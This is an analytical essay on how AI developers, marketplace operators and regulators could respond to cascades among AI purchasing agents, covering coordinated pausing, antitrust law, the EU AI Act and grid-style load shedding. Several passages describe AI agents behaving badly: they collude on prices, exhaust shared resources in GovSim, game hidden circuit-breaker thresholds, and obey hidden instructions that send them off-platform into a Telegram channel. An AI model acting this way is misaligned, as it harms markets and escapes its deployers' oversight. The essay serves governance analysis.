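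It is difficult to judge whether a model has passed a risk threshold, even with full access to it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. A company that relies on a rival's publicity may overestimate the rival's model. It may also underestimate the rival's safeguards, because companies keep some of them secret and different techniques can work equally well. Both mistakes make relaxing its own safeguards look safer than it is.

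Even with perfect information, a second careless company leaves the total risk unchanged only under certain conditions. Williams and colleagues point out that some harms, such as those from bad health advice, grow with the number of users, so the second company adds to them. Two models with different strengths can also do more harm together than either could alone.

They also expect standards to erode. One defector could lead many companies to relax their standards at the same time, or each company could accept a series of increases in risk that look too small to matter. For instance, if five firms each make two changes, and each change raises the total risk by 5%, the total risk rises by about 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

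In the procurement market, a rival's conduct is an especially weak reason for a developer not to act. Someone who wants weapons advice needs only one unguarded model, but *r* depends on how many agents reorder at once, so B cannot argue that its fast agents add nothing because A's are already fast. If *r* is proportional to the number of fast agents, the fifth firm's agents add as much to it as the first firm's did, and any firm that slows its agents down reduces it by the same amount.

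### Limits a firm can put on its own agents

A's options depend on how its customers run their agents. Reid and colleagues describe an agent as a model inside a harness, plus a scaffold. The harness is the software that turns the model's outputs into actions and feeds the results back, and the scaffold provides tools such as memory or a payment service. If A supplies the harness, it can add a limit there for every customer. If a hospital runs A's model in an open-source harness, A may have to retrain the model, restrict access to it or ask the hospital to make the change.

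Limiting how fast agents act is the closest match to the procurement cascade, but its effect depends on how the delays are set. If 600 of A's agents react to the same supplier's failure and each waits exactly ten minutes, they all reach the next supplier at once. With random waits of up to ten minutes, about one agent arrives per second, and the supplier has time to mark itself out of stock before most of them order.

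A spending limit stops an agent from following a cascade from supplier to supplier. For example, if a hospital's agent places glove orders of $2,000 and may spend $5,000 an hour on replacements, it could reorder twice before it had to ask a person. Reid and colleagues note that a harness can include such approval checkpoints. The limit works even if A never sees the operator's figure for *r*, but the hospital must have someone awake to approve the third order if it needs gloves at three in the morning.

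A could also have its agents refuse to deal with counterparties that cannot prove who they are. This protects against fraud and instructions from unknown agents, but it would do little here because the suppliers are genuine. Requiring agents to confirm that the next supplier has stock before they order would be more useful.

Withdrawal needs the most careful rules. If A's agents stop with orders half placed, they may cause new failures, so they should complete their open orders and take no new ones. A also needs a test for when to return. If *r* is proportional to the number of agents that reorder at once, A's exit lowers it to 0.68 and A's return raises it back to 0.85, so a rule of returning whenever *r* is below 0.8 would have A leaving and returning indefinitely. A should instead estimate what *r* will be once its agents are back, or bring them back in stages. On the same assumption,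 seven tenths of its agents could return before *r* reached 0.8.

### The objection that customers will go to rivals

The usual objection to acting alone is that it loses business to competitors. Rodriguez (2026) argues in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that every week a company holds back gives its rivals time to release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. So no company wants to slow down first, even if they all agree that slowing down would make AI safer.

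The objection applies much more to withdrawing an agent than to limiting one. A hospital whose agent sometimes waits a few minutes still has a working agent, and A could apply the delay only while *r* is above 0.8. Restraint can also attract business. Williams and colleagues mention that a company known for safety may find customers, partners and staff more easily, be better prepared for regulation and suffer less damage to its reputation after an incident, but they do not measure these possible benefits against the cost.

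Lost customers also do not all go to a rival. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that American labs would lose some revenue in a slowdown, but that it would not necessarily go to Chinese labs. In the procurement market, a hospital that leaves A might go back to human buyers, who do not reorder within seconds, and the harm would return only if it bought from B instead.

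ChinaTalk's further argument, that a slower leader would also slow its followers, does not apply here, because B's agents can keep trading without anything from A's. The argument rests on ChinaTalk's estimate that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from the leaders' models and methods.

The objection is strongest in the long run, because if all of A's customers eventually moved to agents that reorder within seconds, *r* would climb back to 0.85 and A would have lost the business for nothing. But a hospital would probably need weeks to choose and install a new purchasing agent, and A's step would keep working until then. That may be long enough to get through an emergency and to find out whether the other four firms will follow.

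## The case for developers agreeing in advance to act together

If the five firms had already agreed what each would do when *r* passed 0.8, Firm A would not have to act first and wait to see who follows. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023) is the most developed design for such an agreement. It deals with dangerous models, so the firms would have to adapt it to a market in which every model has passed its tests.

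### Coordinated pausing

The scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and keeps it off the market. The developer also pauses work on similar models, restricts access to those already in use and stops publishing related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
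4. The developer of the failed model contains it, finds out why it failed, makes it safer and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume only after they reach a safety threshold.

An ordinary if-then commitment has no equivalent of step 3, so it doesn't require other developers to stop when one developer's model fails. Alaga and Schuett expect similar models to develop similar capabilities, so if only one developer stopped, another might soon release something just as dangerous. When one model's failure halts everyone, each developer also has a reason to help its rivals pass, for instance by sharing safety research.

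Alaga and Schuett leave open how bad a result must be to count as a failure and how alike two models must be to count as similar. They want the bar for a pause to be very high because pausing is so intrusive, and they suggest that ending a pause may require a model to pass harder tests than the ones it failed.

They describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who can hold developers to it.

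| Version | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor that tests every developer's models | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator |

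Alaga and Schuett like voluntary pausing least, since a single developer that ignored pressure to pause might be enough to cause severe harm. A contract is stronger, but courts in many countries cannot easily force a company to keep its promise, so a developer could refuse to pause and pay the fine. Large penalties tied to revenue would make that less attractive. The Frontier Model Forum could also make pausing a condition of membership, so developers would not need a contract with one another.

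Alaga and Schuett find the mutual auditor particularly promising. It would apply the same tests and thresholds to everyone, and could tell the other developers about a failure without the developers having to talk to each other. But companies that could lose billions of dollars in a pause may not want to give one auditor so much power. Alaga and Schuett would eventually like the law to require pauses.

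Companies could also misuse the scheme. A leading developer might dishonestly trigger a pause to hold its competitors back, and a developer that had fallen behind might do the same to catch up. Alaga and Schuett hope that open testing and protection for whistleblowers would make such misuse risky. They acknowledge that they had no empirical evidence for the scheme's benefits.

### A version for the procurement market

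Alaga and Schuett mention in a footnote that other tests, including tests of how AI systems cooperate, could trigger the scheme, but they leave this to future work. In the procurement market, the first two steps never start because no model fails a test. The firms need to replace those steps with a shared measure, a named party to declare that the trigger has fired, and a fixed share of the response for each firm.

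The shared measure is *r*, which the operator already tracks. An agreement would have to set both the limit on *r* and how the operator calculates it. With a one-minute average, a single missed delivery might set off the response, but with a one-day average, a cascade could finish before anyone noticed.

The caller declares that *r* has passed the limit, and the declaration binds all five firms. The operator has the data to do this, but if it earns a fee on each order, it loses money whenever it declares. An auditor with no stake in the trade could use the operator's records to make the declaration instead. Making one of the five firms the caller would invite the kind of misuse that worries Alaga and Schuett.

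Fixed shares determine how much each firm must do. If *r* is proportional to the number of agents that reorder at once, lowering it from 0.85 to 0.8 requires about 6% fewer of them. Firm A could achieve this alone by slowing 29% of its agents, but if all five firms take part, each has to slow only 6%. The agreement could aim for 0.7 to leave some margin, much as Alaga and Schuett suggest harder tests for restarting. Each firm would then slow about 18% of its agents, whereas A alone would have to slow 88%.

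Percentages adjust for each firm's size but can still be unfair. If B's agents already wait ten minutes before they reorder, B has done its part, so the agreement should count only fast agents.

Small shares would not help in the threshold game, where nothing improves until three firms pause completely. The firms could instead use a rota that goes through all ten possible trios in turn. Each firm would pause for six triggers out of ten and average 10 − 0.6 × 3 = 8.2, the same as with the payments described earlier. When a firm's turn came, it would get 7 by pausing and 0 by dropping out, so it would have no reason to cheat. The rota would also end the bargaining over which three should act.

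The investigation in step 4 also needs a new owner. No developer has a failed model to examine, and A cannot tell from its own logs why B's agents rushed to the same supplier. The agreement should specify who will combine the five firms' logs and what each firm must hand over.

### Pledges that depend on other firms

Firms that cannot agree on a full scheme might make a conditional pledge, such as "we will pause if at least two others do". The table compares one firm's results in the threshold game if it makes this pledge and if it stays out. It assumes that firms keep their pledges and that firms that stay out do not pause.

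| Other firms that pledge | This firm stays out | This firm pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 7 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 |
| 4 | 10 | 7 |

The pledge removes the loss of 3 that a firm would suffer if it paused with too few others, which can change the firm's decision. If A thinks each rival has a one-in-five chance of joining, it should pledge, even though the earlier calculation showed that it should not pause unconditionally. The chance that exactly two others pledge is 15%, and A would then gain 7 by joining them. The chance that three or four others pledge is only 3%, and A would then have been 3 better off outside. On average, pledging leaves A better off by about 1.

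But even with the pledge, each developer would still rather not be one of the three. Once three rivals have pledged, A gets 10 by staying out and 7 by joining. A therefore has less reason to pledge when it is confident that the others will, and it does better to stay out if it thinks each rival has more than about a 69% chance of pledging.

The firms could try to prevent this with a rule that nobody pauses unless all five sign. A firm that refused would get nothing if the other four followed the rule, but they would have little reason to follow it. If E refused, the other four could take turns providing three pauses and average 10 − 0.75 × 3 = 7.75 each instead of 0. E could expect this, and would get 10.

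In the linear game, the same pledge makes a group of three possible. If A, B and C are the only ones to pledge, each gets 2 × 3 − 3 = 3. If C openly withdraws, that releases the other two and all three get 0. But if C secretly keeps trading while A and B pause, it gets 4, so the pledge needs good verification.

### What firms would need to verify

Read literally, "we will pause if two others do" could leave A, B and C each waiting for the other two to begin. The pledge should instead depend on how many firms have signed, and the caller should start the pause for all of them at once. This also helps with Irving's objection that companies rarely act on ambiguous signs of what rivals are doing, because managers would only have to follow a signal.

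After the signal, each firm needs to know that the others have kept to the agreement. The operator can measure how quickly an agent reorders, but it may not know whose model runs the agent, particularly if the agent reaches the market through another company's product. Every agent would need an identity label that names its developer and that B could not change to avoid having its agents counted. The checks also have to be quick, because a monthly report would come too late for a firm that must decide today whether to keep its agents slow.

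Even a correct label may not show whether B is running the version it tested. For frontier models, Alaga and Schuett suggest checking this by comparing hashes, which are short digital fingerprints of a model's weights, or by comparing answers to a secret set of questions. Companies often update models after release, so a single check at the start would not be enough.

A pause in training is harder to verify. In June 2026, the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published what amounts to a conditional pledge. It expected that Anthropic would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Several well-resourced labs in different countries would have to stop under the same conditions and confirm that the others had stopped. They would also have to settle "what triggers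 it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates."

### Existing agreements between companies

The closest existing arrangement among developers is the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement, announced in March 2025. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Sharing a warning is a much smaller commitment than acting on one, and Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, found very few public details of how the members share information.

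The Forum's members are cautious even about sharing information. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports testimony by Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, on distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's. He testified that members had been conservative in discussing how to identify distillation and, because of antitrust concerns, had not discussed how to counter it. The Forum also could not bind every firm whose agents might matter, because SpaceXAI and smaller developers are not members.

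In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's public models, each using its own internal evaluations. An equivalent test for the procurement market would put all five firms' agents into one simulated market and make a supplier fail. That could reveal the cascade that the five separate tests missed.

Deployers could make joint testing part of the common rules in what Reid and colleagues call federated governance. Hospitals and manufacturers could agree to admit only agents that had passed the joint test, and to report failed orders to a shared log so that the rest would learn of one hospital's trouble. A joint response plan could then set how far each of them should slow its agents when *r* passes 0.8.

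A plan that relies on deployers does not need the developers' consent, because a deployer such as a hospital can limit how fast its agent acts no matter which developer supplied it. But there may be thousands of deployers and only five developers, and negotiating with each deployer would take far too long. The marketplace would therefore probably have to put the plan in its terms of entry.

### The calls for a shared pace

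Since the summer of 2026, people inside the leading AI companies have been asking for coordination on a much larger question, the speed of AI development. In July, senior employees of several labs signed a statement that acknowledged the incentive problem they face, "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

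On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which set out three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators employee-level access, industry and democratic governments would jointly govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek safety coordination with China. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first step, and Altman promised OpenAI would follow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. On 29 September, the leading labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

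In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. He still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, which is hard to reconcile with his company's conditional pledge in June. On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how much smarter than humans AI may become. Labs would have to prove their safeguards before passing each limit. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reported no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

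Slowing development, like pausing training, would leave *r* unchanged, but some of the arrangements for a slowdown could be useful. Evaluators with employee-like access to firm B could check whether it had changed its reordering rule, which outsiders might struggle to confirm.

Several critics object that the companies would be writing rules for their own industry. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, argues that a few commercially aligned companies cannot set the rules for such an important technology "behind an antitrust waiver". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. In the procurement market, the five firms could likewise keep a newcomer out by choosing a limit that their own agents meet easily and the newcomer's do not.

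### Antitrust law

US law has long treated agreements between competitors with suspicion. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade, and courts usually apply one of two tests to them:

- Some agreements are illegal per se, which means that a court condemns them without considering the reasons for them. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output.
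- Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, where they weigh the benefits for competition against the harm to it.

A coordinated pause resembles a restriction of output, because competitors agree not to develop or sell something. If a court classed it that way, their safety reasons would not be a defense. Those reasons might also carry little weight under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association argued that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition produces better results.

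Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with frontier AI because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people outside the deal. But a company's lawyers must also consider years of litigation and damages of three times the loss. Private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can sue even when federal agencies don't.

His longer paper compares the antitrust risk of the four versions of coordinated pausing. Voluntary pausing carries little risk, because a Section 1 case requires an agreement and a firm that decides alone has made none. A pausing agreement carries the most risk. The mutual auditor is easier to defend, since each developer signs only with the auditor, but one developer's failed test would still restrict another's output. A pause that the law requires does not violate antitrust law. The features that make a pause reliable, such as binding promises, verification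 and penalties, also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

The same reasoning helps to compare the designs for the procurement market. The fund through which D and E pay A, B and C to pause looks legally dangerous, because competitors would be paying each other not to trade. Alaga and Schuett warn against output limits that let developers profit and against retaliation towards firms that stay out. A rota needs no payments, but it is still an agreement to withdraw. Slowing the agents is probably safer, since the hospitals would still get their gloves, though a plaintiff could argue that the hospitals are paying partly for speed.

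The firms might also argue that the market cannot work without common rules. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a case about college sport, the Supreme Court declined to apply the per se rule because competitors in some industries have to accept joint restraints for the product to exist. Teams cannot play each other, for example, unless they agree on the size of the field. Felstead suggests that a mutual auditor with objective tests could draw on this reasoning. Firms in a marketplace that keeps collapsing into cascades might be able to make a similar argument, particularly if the operator writes the rule and publishes only *r* and whether each firm complied, so that no firm sees a rival's orders.

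On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, largely through the public exchange that followed Amodei's first essay. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous." According to Huamani, they do not object to companies slowing down individually. The allegations are unproven, but they rely on public statements rather than a signed contract, which suggests that developers can be sued even without a formal agreement.

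### The reply that firms need no exemption

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". AI companies have since approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Many antitrust officials think AI developers do not need an antitrust exemption to work together on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects their reactions. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the leading companies from competitors. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, argued that the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration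 on safety and security. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, invited any lab with a concern to come and discuss it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes Altman, who also sees no need to wait for an exemption before starting work on safety.

Much of this disagreement arises because people have different kinds of cooperation in mind. Woodward referred to a 2014 policy statement in which the two agencies reassured companies that they could share technical information about cyberattacks. By the same logic, the five firms could probably share incident reports and warnings about *r*. But the statement does not settle whether competitors may coordinate their output or release dates, and Mondaq expects a joint slowdown to raise greater concerns. So the officials' reply is convincing for shared warnings but much less so for a joint withdrawal.

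Existing law offers limited help with the harder cases. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, but Felstead notes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) that it excludes agreements to restrict output. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They have since asked for comments on new ones, and in September 2026 the Justice Department was considering guidance on AI safety.

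Two months later, on 17 November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a poll of antitrust experts. Their most common view was that AI companies need no exemption but that guidance would help. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department gives its view of a specific plan before anyone carries it out.

These letters often take months, which is too slow for a lab that has just discovered a danger. The five firms could wait that long, because they can write their plan long before the trigger fires. However, a favourable letter would not stop private plaintiffs from suing, as the subscribers did in September.

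A bipartisan bill could offer stronger protection. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act on 23 July 2026. It would protect companies that share information about certain AI security risks, help each other address them or coordinate delays in developing or releasing AI. A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address those risks, and the Justice Department could still ask a court to stop conduct that violated antitrust law. A Just Security article supports the bill, and its writers had developed an earlier legislative proposal on the subject.

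The bill only partly fits the procurement market. It covers certain serious risks to critical infrastructure, which might include a cascade that left hospitals without supplies but probably not one that delayed ball bearings. It protects delays in developing or releasing AI, but the five firms want to slow agents they released long ago. Companies would also have to notify the Justice Department before a coordinated delay. Firms with a fixed-share plan could file that notice when they signed the plan, but firms that began negotiating at 0.85 would have to stop and file it while orders kept failing.

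## The case for giving the duty to regulators or infrastructure operators

When *r* reaches 0.85, the operator of the procurement market already has the records that show the rise, and it can delay orders on its own platform no matter whose agents place them. It does not have to find partners or negotiate with competitors. This is the main argument for giving the duty to a party that stands between the firms, such as a marketplace, or above them, such as a government.

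The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international organisation, proposes in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) that such duties should follow each party's actual control over models, interfaces, permissions and applications, its access to information, and its ability to respond. In the procurement market, each developer controls a model, each hospital controls what its agent may spend, and the operator controls the interface that every order passes through. By this standard, the operator should handle the emergency and the developers should repair the reordering rule afterwards.

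### What an operator can do

Suppose the operator holds back a random 18% of replacement orders for a few minutes. If *r* is proportional to the number of orders that arrive at once, it falls from 0.85 to about 0.7, and each initial failure leads to about 3.3 failed orders in total instead of 6.7. Orders from A's and B's agents join the same queue, so a hospital cannot avoid the delay by switching between them, and no developer loses customers to a rival by complying.

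An operator can also ration what agents use. Reid and colleagues suggest that the infrastructure behind a shared resource could charge for it or set quotas, with automatic limits that tighten as total use rises and eventually pause the whole system. They cite GovSim, a set of simulations by Piatti and colleagues in which language models shared resources such as a fishery or a pasture. Given neutral instructions, the models quickly exhausted the resource in most rounds, although a sustainable strategy was available. Older research found that resources shared by people can last if use is monitored, quotas are enforceable and penalties grow with repeated violations. A marketplace can provide all of these, whereas a single developer can restrain only its own agents.

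The operator's advantage is even clearer with price collusion. The firms profit from it, and one firm's logs may show only a series of sensible price changes. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a retail marketplace compares price movements across all its sellers, finds that several agents are raising prices together, and automatically suspends them.

Operators of other kinds of infrastructure have similar powers. Many agents use the same tools, such as a translation service or a market data feed, from public registries. If an attacker hides instructions in one of these tools, the registry's operator can withdraw it for everyone. Otherwise, each developer or deployer would have to discover the problem and block the tool separately.

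### Halting several platforms at once

An operator can control only its own platform. Suppose hospitals and manufacturers use two marketplaces with equal numbers of agents, and *r* is 0.85 on the first and 0.6 on the second. The first closes for an hour to stop a cascade, and 70% of its agents move to the second. The second now has 1.7 times as many agents, which raises its *r* to 0.6 × 1.7 = 1.02, and cascades there no longer die out. Slowing orders would probably drive away fewer agents than closing the market, but the two operators might still need to act together.

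Reid and colleagues found neither a forum nor clear legal cover for this kind of joint halt. Each part of a solution has a precedent. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers, software registries can return to an earlier version, and computer emergency response teams coordinate organisations during cyberattacks. But no standards body has brought the operators together to combine these parts for AI agents.

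The legal uncertainty could make operators too reluctant to halt their markets. If an operator halts its market, customers who miss deliveries will know whom to blame, even if the halt prevented something worse. If it does nothing, it is harder to single out, because many other companies also did nothing. A government could help by naming a body to convene the operators and by protecting those that halt in good faith, much as the bill now before Congress would protect AI companies that coordinate a delay.

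### What the European Union can order

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission direct powers over providers of general-purpose AI models. A provider is roughly a company that develops a model and puts it on the market under its own name. Since 2 August 2026, *Article 93* of the Act has allowed the Commission to request that a provider meet its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the article as a power to require action.

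The Commission can use this power even if the provider has broken no rule. It may request mitigation when its evaluation of a model raises "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". The clause on restricting or withdrawing a model does not mention a breach either, though any measure must be necessary and appropriate. So in principle the Commission could act on firm A's model even though it had passed every test.

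It is harder to say whether the procurement cascade is a systemic risk, because the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3* can be read either way. They require a systemic risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities at least equal to those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. A large enough cascade could meet the last two conditions, but a simple script could also cancel an order and place another within seconds, so the risk may not be specific to advanced models. The Commission could reply that hospitals would never have trusted a simple script with their purchasing, so only advanced models could have caused a cascade of this size.

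The procedure also deals with one model at a time. The Act's panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, but under *Article 90* the alert must give the contact point of the model's provider. *Article 91* directs requests for documents to the provider of "the general-purpose AI model concerned". *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate that model and access it, including its source code. If the AI Office tested A's model alone, it would probably find what A found. To reproduce the cascade, it would have to open five evaluations and run all five models in one simulated market, which *Article 92* does not rule out.

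These powers do not cover the company that runs the marketplace. The Act defines an "operator" as a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor. A company does not become any of these just by hosting a market where other firms' agents trade. It might count as a distributor if it also supplied the agents, or as a deployer if it used some of its own.

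National authorities have a separate power over AI systems rather than the models inside them. Under Article 82, they can require changes to a high-risk system that endangers people even though it complies with the Act. This is close to the power needed when an interaction-level trigger fires, but buying supplies is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

The last paragraph of Article 93 may be the most promising provision for a response planned in advance. If a provider in talks with the AI Office offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding. Each of the five firms could commit to slowing a fixed share of its agents whenever the operator reported *r* above 0.8. No firm would then have to rely on a rival's promise, because each would owe its duty to the Commission. But the Commission would first have to establish that the cascade was a systemic risk.

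### Laws in the United States

California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, places its duties on developers of frontier models. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can seek penalties if they don't. The law does not let the state order a pause or withdraw a model.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk also fits the procurement cascade poorly. It covers a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a frontier model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight. If a cascade left hospitals without supplies and 60 patients died, it would pass the threshold for deaths but involve none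 of these acts.

Like the California law, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, places its duties on large developers, who must publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither law requires a marketplace to slow its traffic. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so nobody can use it to compel a firm to act.

New powers would achieve little without people and procedures to use them. In August 2026, the World Internet Conference assessed how prepared 24 countries were. Sixteen had relatively stable arrangements for detecting and monitoring risks, but only about 40% had them for emergency response and recovery, and five had them for controlling how AI is deployed and what it is permitted to do. The assessment relied on public information, so it may have missed confidential plans.

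### How power grids assign the response in advance

Electricity regulators faced a similar problem long ago and solved it with automatic load shedding, which disconnects some customers to save the rest of the grid. The generators on an interconnected grid turn in step at a common frequency. When a power station fails and demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. If it falls too far, more generators disconnect to protect themselves, which worsens the shortage and can black out the whole grid.

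To prevent this, automatic switches called relays measure the frequency at local substations and disconnect preset blocks of customers when the frequency reaches set levels. Under the North American reliability standard PRC-006, planning bodies design a scheme for their area, and each utility must install the automatic disconnection that the scheme assigns to it.

Britain's scheme operated on 9 August 2019, when a wind farm and a gas-fired power station failed at almost the same time after a lightning strike. Ofgem, the British energy regulator, reported that the grid's frequency fell to 48.8 hertz. This set off the first stage, which is designed to shed about 5% of demand, and about a million customers lost power. The network companies restored power within about 45 minutes.

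Nobody negotiates in such an emergency because the regulators, planners and utilities have already settled the trigger, the shares and the order of the stages. Each relay measures the frequency at its own location, so it does not need a message from another utility. The relays respond in a fraction of a second, so a utility cannot wait to see whether its neighbours act first. Utilities must also wait for the system operator's request before reconnecting customers. One British network company paid £1.5 million because it began reconnecting customers too early, although this caused no harm.

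The procurement market could use a similar scheme, with the operator's software in place of the relays. The table gives invented settings, again on the assumption that *r* is proportional to the number of orders that arrive at once.

| When *r* reaches | Share of replacement orders the operator delays | *r* after the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10% | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 25% | 0.68 |
| 1.0 | 50% | 0.50 |

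The scheme could also delay manufacturers' orders before delaying any from hospitals. A public authority has a better claim than a marketplace to decide whose orders should wait.

### What AI agents lack for the same design

Frequency is a physical quantity that every utility can measure independently, but the firms have to trust the operator's calculation of *r*. *r* also measures only one kind of harm. It would not detect price collusion or malicious instructions that spread from agent to agent, so each of these would need its own measure and limit.

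Agents may also change their behaviour if they know the limit. If a hospital's agent learned that delays would begin at 0.8, it might rush to order at 0.78, and enough such agents would push *r* over the limit. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend that operators hide their circuit breakers' trigger conditions from participants. Hiding them makes it harder for the five firms to check that the operator is following the agreement. As a compromise, the operator could publish the planned response but let its software pick the exact limit at random each day, for example between 0.75 and 0.8. An auditor could later check that the operator had acted when it should have.

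A grid regulator also knows which utilities exist and can assign a share to each. The number of AI agents is a much less reliable guide to how many people or organisations are behind them. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. If a marketplace allowed each agent one replacement order every ten minutes, a hospital could register fifty agents and place fifty orders every ten minutes. The marketplace would have to set quotas per organisation and verify who each agent worked for.

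A platform that registers its members can identify their agents, but Reid and colleagues find that agents running on their owners' own computers have no comparable source of identity. Websites had a similar problem until Let's Encrypt began issuing free, automated security certificates that nearly everyone accepts, but agents have no equivalent. Withdrawing an agent's credentials is also difficult, because without a central provider no one can reliably notify everyone who might check them.

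The power to compel also varies with the setting. A marketplace operator can refuse orders from agents that break its rules, so on its own platform it has much of the power that load shedding on a grid requires. Load shedding is therefore a good model for the procurement market but a poor one for open environments, where nobody has that power.

### Mistaken halts and commercial interests

An automatic scheme will sometimes act on a bad reading. If the operator calculates *r* every minute and one reading in a thousand is falsely high, it will have about 1.4 false alarms a day. Waiting for three high readings in a row would reduce this to about one in 1,900 years if the errors were independent, but real errors tend to persist. A supplier's software might report successful deliveries as failures for an hour, making all sixty readings wrong. Waiting for three readings would also delay the response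 by two minutes in a cascade that spreads within seconds.

A mild first stage is better protection against false alarms. Briefly delaying a tenth of replacement orders is a nuisance, whereas closing the market could leave a hospital without gloves. The later stages can require stronger evidence because the operator has already begun to slow the cascade.

The operator's commercial interests are harder to deal with. If it charges for failed orders too, each initial failure brings in about 6.7 fees at *r* = 0.85, compared with 5 at 0.8. An operator that also sells its own purchasing agents could use a halt to hurt competitors. But buyers will eventually leave a market that keeps failing, so the operator has some reason to act, though perhaps later than its customers would like.

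One argument for a legal duty to act, rather than a mere power, is that a power lets the operator choose when to use it. A regulator could ban fees on failed orders, require the same delay for the operator's own agents, and have an auditor compare the record of *r* with the operator's actions.

### Agents beyond a platform or a border

The EU AI Act covers providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. But restricting the EU market would leave the same agents running elsewhere. If EU buyers ran 30% of each firm's agents, removing them all would lower *r* from 0.85 to about 0.6. European hospitals would lose their agents, while buyers in other regions would benefit from a calmer market without giving up theirs. Governments can therefore free-ride on one another much as firms do.

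Cooperation between governments is still limited. Only seven of the 24 countries in the World Internet Conference's assessment had relatively stable arrangements for sharing risk information across borders and holding joint exercises.

Other agents may avoid the platform. A hospital could let its agent order from suppliers by email, where the marketplace cannot slow the agent down. An agent can also leave a platform without its deployer's knowledge. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration by the security company Zenity Labs, which used hidden instructions to make an agent open a new chat connection. An attacker's bot could then send the agent messages over Telegram.

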